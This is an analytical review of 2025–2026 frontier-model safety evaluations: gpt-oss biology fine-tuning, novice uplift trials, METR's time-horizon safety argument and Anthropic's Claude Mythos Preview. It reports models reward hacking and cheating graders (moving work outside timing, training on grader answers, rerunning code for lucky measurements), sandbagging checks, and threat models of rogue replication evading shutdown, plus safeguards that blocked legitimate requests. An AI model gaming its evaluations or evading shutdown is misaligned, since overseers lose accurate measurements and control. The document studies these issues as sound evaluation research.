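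OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. Because its greatest weakness compared with experts was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they had o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to identify them. OpenAI's training methods were probably better than those of most attackers, so this training is a good stand-in for an attacker's, in the sense that Redwood Research describes.

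| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point higher | About equal |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Long questions about creating a threat | Lower | Within the noise |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

On four further exams from SecureBio, the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Some of the improvement came from removing refusals. The released version scored zero on the long threat questions because it declined to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity, the model had not been refusing, and training barely helped. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what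 open models could do in biology without significantly advancing the frontier.

They list several reasons their tests may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also gave the rival open models no equivalent training, so the study understates what those models could do and overstates how much of a step gpt-oss was.

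The conclusion depends heavily on which models gpt-oss is compared with. OpenAI compared it with o3, which it had classed as below High. Only weeks earlier, however, OpenAI had treated a model that performed much like o3 as High. If the real threshold lay slightly below o3, the same scores would have been a reason not to release the weights. The comparison with existing open models has a similar weakness. OpenAI counted the small gain in capability over those models in favour of releasing gpt-oss, although it had treated a small gain in ChatGPT agent as part of a dangerous accumulation. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could reach a high level of risk without a clear jump in capability in any one of them.

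### What novices did with the models

The best evidence on whether 2025 models helped beginners in a laboratory came after these decisions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial mentioned at the start, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

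The trial centered on three tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). On growing cells alone, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

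In the transcripts, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, which may explain why their help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect on computer-based work. It gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 with a technical background typically did one task each under one condition. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, participants with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did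 better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the best performance the models could give.

The two results are compatible, because a model can supply much of the knowledge needed for laboratory work without supplying the manual skill or the right reagents.

Forecasters had expected the models to help much more in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the laboratory results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true share. The virologists overestimated most, at 40%. After they learned the results, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

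A small update was appropriate because the trial was weak evidence of no effect. With nine successes in total, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the effect on a typical task at 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect or doubled a novice's chances. In such cases, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference".

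Anthropic's thresholds can serve as such limits. Both upper bounds are below 2.8, the uplift Anthropic considered acceptable, and far below 5. So mid-2025 models probably did not exceed the thresholds for people like these under these conditions. But the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants had eight weeks and no outside help. A group with some training and a year to work might gain more from the same models. The results also don't rule out higher uplift from later models, which may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences.

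### Whether the precaution was warranted

Neither company had the results of the laboratory trial when it made its decision, so the results do not make those decisions wrong. The argument for the precaution is that its burden was small relative to the possible harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

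The experts' estimates give a rough idea of the stakes. The median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and screening of DNA orders was compulsory. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that difference amounts to 850 expected deaths a year. Even if there were only a 5% chance that a model has this ability, the measures would save about 40 lives a year in expectation, which would justify them. These numbers are very uncertain, because forecasters misjudged both the models and the novices, and one company's filters are only part of the measures they considered.

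The safeguards also had drawbacks. Anthropic reported that its safeguards moderately increased computing costs and blocked some legitimate requests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent not to give detailed practical help on dual-use topics, which include some work on vaccines. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of the answers that its monitor flagged were harmless. These restrictions hardly matter to most users, but they hinder biologists, so both companies planned exemptions for vetted researchers.

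One objection is that "cannot rule out" can make a threshold unfalsifiable. Opus 4's uplift was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic still could not rule out danger. As models approach the maximum score on these tests, fewer results could reassure a developer, so the safeguards become permanent by default. OpenAI classed GPT-5 as High in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent, and it was still treating its new models as High in biology in 2026. Sceptics had called the evidence thin even before these decisions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative.

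The objection is partly right. Sonnet 4 shows that a model could still pass in 2025, and later models are more capable, so keeping the safeguards does not by itself show that no result could lift them. But neither company publicly said what result would be enough. Anthropic came closest by publishing a limit of 2.8. It could have committed to dropping the safeguards if the whole 95% interval from a large enough laboratory trial fell below that limit.

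The precaution still seems justified for both models, because the developers could reverse it and the trend gave them good reason to expect models to reach the threshold soon. Neither reason applies easily to gpt-oss. The precaution there would have been to withhold the weights, which would have burdened legitimate users much more, and OpenAI could not undo a release.

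## GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: a safety argument built on a trend

In its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), METR used a trend to argue that these models, and the ones OpenAI would probably develop next, were too weak to cause two kinds of catastrophe. For Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, by contrast, the trend was a reason to add safeguards.

One threat is the automation of AI research, which METR defined as AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run, and evade shutdown. Both could begin inside a company before it releases anything, so METR wanted a bound on the capabilities of models that did not exist yet. It checked that the newest model was on trend, projected the trend forward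 and compared the projection with what each threat would require.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In August, METR concluded that further "incremental development" was very unlikely to bring either threat. It defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no risky change in the model's design or in what it could access. Since o3's horizon was 94 minutes, another improvement of the same proportion would raise the horizon to about 3 hours 20 minutes.

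METR acknowledged that the definition was circular, since a model that jumped further would not count as incremental and so could not prove the claim wrong. In November METR reduced this problem by making a claim about the next six months instead, although it still assumed that OpenAI would make no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That was 18% longer than GPT-5's horizon three and a half months earlier, a pace at which doubling would take more than a year. The result still fell between the predictions of METR's 7-month and 4-month doubling trends, because GPT-5 had been ahead of the slower one. METR also gave the new model two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer over 20 hours, including a program that tells users when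 and where to stargaze. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had.

### Projecting six months ahead

METR made the projection with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing data many times. METR's version, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. A model that is good at one task in a family is often good at the others, so treating the tasks as unrelated would understate the uncertainty.

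The projection had three steps:

1. From each sample, METR estimated both the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons over past years and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It moved that horizon 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had had an equally capable model before the release, and extended it at the sample's growth rate.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections from all the samples.

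METR estimated the growth rate and the horizon from the same sample, which matters because both depend on the tasks in it. A sample with many tasks that only the newest model can do gives both a long horizon and fast growth. If METR had drawn the two numbers separately, it would have paired long horizons with fast growth less often, and the upper end of its range would probably have been too low.

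The projected horizon for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured one. Mid-April is about 150 days after the release, or 210 with the shift. Growing fivefold in 210 days requires a doubling every three months. A model that started at 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the interval, would need to double only every six months. The shift is a substantial allowance, since it raises every projected value by about 40% at a 4-month doubling time.

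METR then raised the bound to a round 20 hours because it believed most ways of extrapolating the trend would stay below that figure. At a 4-month doubling time, the extra margin equals about ten weeks of progress. METR had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything about unreleased models. Confidential information, which outsiders cannot check, later made METR more confident in the 20-hour figure.

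The bootstrap covers only uncertainty within the trend, so the 97.5th percentile does not mean a 97.5% chance of staying below the bound. If there were a 10% chance of a trend break, and half of such breaks exceeded the projection, the total chance of exceeding it would be about 7% instead of 2.5%. Most of that risk would come from trend breaks, which METR left out of the calculation. METR described the extrapolation as very uncertain for this reason, and noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

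### From hours to threats

A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as recreating a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or roughly five hours, so the model would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

METR argued that this was too unreliable for a tenfold speed-up. If reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, a programmer cannot become ten times as fast, even if the AI writes instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need almost full automation with very little checking. Rogue replication would also need reliability, because the model would have to run complex operations while avoiding police and fraud investigators.

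METR also expected models to do worse in real work than on its tasks. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In a METR trial described in its progress report, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. On a few of the same tasks, an AI agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

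This is the least quantitative step of the argument, because METR had no measurement linking time horizons to research speed-up. The assumption that benchmarks overstate ability was also weaker for some kinds of work. Cotra points out that by early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Both projects were very precisely specified, as is some of the engineering at an AI company.

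### Checks for an underestimate

An argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous fails if the tests underestimated the model, so METR looked for ways its tests might have done so. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the model had a time horizon of less than an hour, which was worse than with METR's scaffold. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, but the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million.

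How METR scored cheating made more difference. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. If METR had counted them as successes and also dropped seven faulty tasks, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes.

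METR wrote that even this figure seemed "far from concerning". That is reasonable for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself, but the safety argument depended on the projection. Starting from 5 hours 15 minutes with the same growth rates would have raised the projection from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 26 hours, above the 20-hour bound. METR was right to count cheating as failure, since the cheating runs don't show the ability the task was meant to test. Still, the safety margin was smaller than the comparison of 2 hours 42 minutes with 20 hours suggests.

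To find the longest time horizon its tasks could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Both figures were too high because taking the best result on each task favors lucky runs. So the tests could show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was far below 20 hours, but they could not have measured the horizon of a later model that reached 20 hours.

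METR also looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, using manual reading and a monitor. The monitor flagged seven runs, but all were false alarms. In earlier tests, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR thought the model could easily have recognized the tests, and admitted that its evidence was weak.

METR had little time for any of this. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

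### Assurances from OpenAI

METR relied on OpenAI for facts that no outside test could establish. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that the measured abilities were consistent with the increase in effective training compute. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

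A trend argument needs such assurances more than an ordinary test does. METR's conclusion did not cover algorithmic breakthroughs or very large increases in computing power, and only OpenAI knew whether it had either under way. OpenAI also had an interest in giving a reassuring answer, and even an honest answer could have been wrong about what its next training run would produce.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it rightly warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator could strengthen the argument by inspecting training plans directly, and METR hoped to work with developers on this.

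### OpenAI's later models against the bound

All the OpenAI models that METR measured from the following months stayed well below both figures.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes |

METR obtained these results on a revised set of tasks that it introduced in January 2026. On those tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes, 46% longer than METR measured in November. Raising the projection by the same 46% gives nearly 20 hours, so the models were even further below it than they appear in the table.

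The central trend also predicted the results well. Starting from 3 hours 57 minutes, a 7-month doubling time would give about 6.5 hours by mid-April 2026, and a 4-month doubling time would give about 9.3 hours. OpenAI's best result almost exactly matched the 7-month prediction, although GPT-5.2 reached that level in December and the next two models did not improve on it.

Staying below the bound is only slight evidence that the method works. A sound 97.5% bound should hold 39 times out of 40, but one that held only 80% of the time would probably have passed this test too, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Telling the two apart would take many more projections.

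The record is also incomplete. METR's claim covered all models that OpenAI developed during the six months, including any it did not release, while the published results cover only released models. METR lists GPT-5.5 among the models for which it had no published horizon. Cheating also complicates the results. In a news report on GPT-5.4, Smith notes that the figure of about 5.7 hours counts the model's attempts to manipulate the scoring as failures.

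The same problem was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. eWeek (2026) reports estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The model came out after the six-month period ended, but under METR's 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a similar model in late April, within that period.

### Other developers' models

METR's bound did not apply to other developers, and a model from one of them briefly appeared to exceed it. On February 20, 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, above the 13 hours 25 minutes it had projected as OpenAI's worst case for April. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, below the projection.

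The mistake was a penalty in METR's curve fitting that discouraged steep curves. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, more than the measured improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. The model had therefore probably exceeded the projected 13 hours 25 minutes, but the tasks could not show whether it had exceeded 20 hours.

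The November report's worst case of 13 hours in April was too low as a bound for the whole industry, largely because of its starting point. Five days after METR published the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. Applying METR's growth from that level gives a worst case of about 24 hours. The method could have produced a reasonable bound for the industry if METR had started from the most capable model.

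METR had good reason to limit its claim. It had assurances only from OpenAI, but the catastrophes it was considering could start at any developer. Concluding that the overall risk was low would require a separate bound on the risk from each company.

### How the trend changed

The projection also depended on a growth rate that METR kept revising. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to 2025, and 118 days for the period since 2024. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by then, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

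In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the revised set of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because the old descriptions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The revision left the long-run doubling time unchanged but shortened recent doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
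|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 1.9 in six months, while one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 4.2. Horizons would have had to grow at about the faster rate to get from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured horizon to the November worst case. Two months later, METR's central estimate of the doubling time for leading models since 2024 was 89 days.

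The trend became steeper because the revision lowered the results of old models and raised those of new ones.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

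None of these models had changed, but GPT-5's result rose on the new tasks by three times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lead over it in the November report. METR attributed most of the differences to the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new evaluation software. It considered the revised set an improvement but acknowledged that the two sets measure slightly different things.

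Part of the apparent acceleration may also come from the scale, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Leading models crossed most of that range in 2024, going from about 6 minutes (GPT-4o) to 38 (o1), which would make progress that year look faster than it was. This cannot explain the later gains, which were all above that range. The longest horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months.

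### Whether the intervals hide real differences

Critics of METR's chart have objected that its wide intervals conceal differences that users find obvious. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly the better model. The task set also provides less evidence than its size suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of attempts at tasks under four minutes, but those results are almost no help in determining whether its horizon is 8 hours or 30. Only tasks near the difficulty at which it fails half the time help much, and the set had few of those.

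METR's researchers reply that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together. Suppose one set of tasks gives two models horizons of 2 and 3 hours, and another gives them 6 and 9. The first model's range of 2 to 6 hours overlaps the second's range of 3 to 9, but the second model's horizon is 50% longer on either set. So the intervals can overlap even when there is strong evidence that one model is better.

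This reply is valid for METR's claim that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest improvement on GPT-5, but not for a comparison with a fixed bound of 20 hours. More long tasks narrow the intervals. With the revised set, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper end of 66 hours, more than five times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set as nearly saturated.

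The published intervals also leave out errors in the human completion times. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the Claude Opus 4.6 result by 25–40%, although METR cautions against relying on those numbers. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Because these corrections are so large, the second digit of a published horizon means very little.

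### Forecasts that aged within weeks

Cotra's January forecast of the longest horizon at the end of 2026 shows how much the choice of growth rate mattered. Around her median of 24 hours, she put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours and used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. Cotra later worked out what the available growth rates would have predicted:

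| Growth rate | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Her 80th percentile forecast was lower than either recent rate implied, although she had taken the 118-day doubling time seriously. She also dated the five-hour horizon to the start of January, although Anthropic had released the model on November 24, so her forecast left out more than a month of growth. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone.

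When she revised her view in early March, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only half her median forecast, so the forecast had not yet failed. She changed her mind because the model had reached 12 hours with ten months of the year left. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, it had also solved 14 at least once and four in every run. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Claude Mythos Preview passed her old 20th percentile in March.

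Cotra doubted that the measure would remain meaningful for long. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts. If an agent can reliably do two-week tasks, a group of agents might complete much longer projects by dividing them up, and the horizon for a single worker could rise faster than exponentially. She expected this to work only partly, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

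That possibility undermines the kind of argument METR made in November 2025, which depends on both a stable trend and a large gap between the projection and dangerous capability levels. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, still thought full automation of AI research in 2026 was unlikely, at around 10%, but she no longer saw a solid trend that anyone could extrapolate to rule it out. A colleague had made such an argument in November, when the longest measured horizon was about two hours. Less than four months later, she judged that it would be "much shakier".

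## Claude Mythos Preview: a model above the trend

METR's safety argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max applied only to models that stayed on trend. Less than five months later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models on a general capability index. The model was also so good at exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from general release. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model to secure widely used software.

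Anthropic reports in its system card that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, before letting staff use the model widely from February 24. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the later restriction on release. thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's next model, that the policy still did not list cyberattacks among its risk areas.

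### How Anthropic detected the jump

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public index scores.

To draw a trend, Anthropic took each Claude model's best-scoring configuration and dropped every model that did not beat all its predecessors. This left only eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic then fitted two straight lines, one before a breakpoint and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

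*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an independent analysis, gives the slopes before and after two of the breakpoints. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The slope before the break is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference between the two results is in the slope after it.

Suppose, for example, that capability has grown by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and that every earlier model lies exactly on that trend line. A new model then scores 6 points above the line. The later slope is the slope of the straight line from the breakpoint to the new model.

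| Breakpoint | Rise expected since then | Actual rise | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before the new model | 2.5 points | 8.5 points | 3.4 |
| 5 months before | 6.25 points | 12.25 points | 2.0 |
| 8 months before | 10 points | 16 points | 1.6 |

The new model is the same in every row, but the later the break, the shorter the period over which its extra 6 points are spread. If d is the model's distance above the old line, s the old slope and t the time since the break, then

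slope ratio = 1 + d / (s × t)

When the break is recent, the ratio also depends heavily on the release date. If the new model had achieved the same score a month earlier, the ratio in the top row would be 6.8, and a month later it would be 2.3. This matters for Mythos Preview because Anthropic, which was not preparing a general release, may have announced it at an earlier stage of development than usual.

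The distance from the old line is a more stable measure because it doesn't depend on where the breakpoint goes. Anthropic's next system card, quoted in the online discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, which is about five months ahead of trend.

### Checks on the measurement

Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to place the model precisely. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, models four and five units above its difficulty should score 98.2% and 99.3%, too close to tell them apart. Anthropic had few benchmarks at Mythos Preview's level, and the error bars on the model's score were large.

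Those error bars are probably still too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items gives only half the spread of drawing a fresh set. Refitting also can't reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

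Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and describes the slope ratio as relatively stable under these changes. Yet it concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. Both statements can be true if the bend is always upward, but then the evidence supports an upward bend much better than it supports any particular ratio.

The most useful check was a walk-forward analysis. For each past release date, Anthropic refitted the index using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a trend break when it was released. This could happen if, for example, developers optimize each model for existing benchmarks and harder benchmarks later reveal a smaller gain. Anthropic describes the analysis but does not report the results.

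The missing result could change the conclusion. Suppose the prior probability of a break is 10% and the method detects 90% of real breaks. A signal then raises the probability to 83% if one in 50 ordinary models also looks like a break when it is new, but only to 33% if one in five does. There is some reason to worry about false alarms, because Ho and colleagues, whose method Anthropic adapted, described their way of detecting accelerations as ad hoc and found a high false positive rate on artificial data.

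A real jump is still the best explanation, since the model also scored well above trend on outside tests of cyber ability, which did not use the AECI. But the AECI alone could not show whether progress had doubled or quadrupled in speed, or whether it had sped up at all beyond this one model.

### From the jump to a conclusion about AI research

Anthropic's policy set a capability threshold for automated research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. The threshold addresses the danger of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, so faster progress counts only if AI causes it.

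Anthropic uses the overall trend to try to rule out an acceleration caused by AI, reasoning that there can't be one if capabilities are not improving faster. This is mostly right, but the trend would also look normal if AI were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as slower growth in computing power. The test did not rule out an AI-caused acceleration for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic needed other evidence.

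Anthropic's automated research tasks were of limited use for assessing Mythos Preview because, like the models just before it, it exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all of them. On one task, which asks for faster low-level code, it achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Anthropic treats 300-fold as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 had achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold therefore raised the score more than changing the model did, and Mythos Preview could well have scored higher with a better scaffold.

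Anthropic made other corrections to the scores too. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before on these tasks. It moved the work outside the timed part of the program in one case, and trained a forecasting model on the grader's answers in another. Anthropic excluded those runs. It also found a bug that had limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and reran Opus 4.6 without the bug.

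Anthropic surveyed 18 people on the model's strengths and limitations. One said it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of staff, one in 18 would be consistent with a share of all staff anywhere from near zero to 27%. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower the counts, as they had for the previous model, but held none this time. Whether the model can replace a junior employee is also a different question from whether it can double the pace of research.

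The conclusion rested mainly on staff's extensive daily use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how a model affects the company's risk assessment, judged that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The system card gives three examples of its failures. The model wrote a technical tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. It gave two confident, contradictory explanations of how a piece of software worked, when a single test would have settled the question. It also reran the same code about 160 times to try to get a favorable speed measurement by chance.

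These serious failures of judgment make it implausible that the model could fully replace researchers. They are weaker evidence against acceleration, since a model that makes such mistakes could still save a lot of time for a researcher who supervises it. Anthropic considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, because a narrow ability strong enough to double the pace of research would be obvious to the people using it. The argument is sensible, but outsiders cannot check its premise.

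Outside testers asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine learning project. It found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. Based on a simpler version of the task, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find what Mythos Preview found. They also saw poor hypothesis testing and overconfident conclusions. The result may not carry over to other types of research, because the task had clear goals and quick feedback, which much AI research lacks. Time limits also kept the model from running as many experiments as it could have used.

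### Who or what caused the gain

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI was not behind the bend in the trend, and they differ in strength.

For its most direct evidence, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify and confirmed that they had received no significant help from AI models. It gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances secret. It admits that this is the evidence it can least support publicly. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's trial did.

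Scale is another possible cause of the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites speculation by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pre-training, and leaks that described the model as the first of a new tier above Opus. This explanation would also mean that automation did not cause the jump, and it would make a lasting acceleration less likely, because moving to a larger model gives a one-time gain.

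Anthropic also argues that any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the trend could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute to the next ones. This is true but not reassuring, because if earlier, weaker models had caused the acceleration, a stronger one would probably cause more of it.

Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic argues that research also requires computing power to test ideas at scale, so progress speeds up by much less than individual productivity. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold.

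Greenblatt disagrees, and estimates that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress only 1.3-fold. Greenblatt's estimate implies a power of about 0.40, so a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. Both calculations use the same survey result, so the conclusion depends on the power, which nobody has measured well.

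The fourfold figure is also doubtful. It came from an informal poll on the company's internal chat, where 130 volunteers chose among fixed options. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds the figure hard to interpret. Taken literally, it could mean that Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast. Greenblatt's low threshold therefore matters less if the true productivity gain was much smaller than fourfold.

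Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the contributions people had claimed, not any that went unnoticed.

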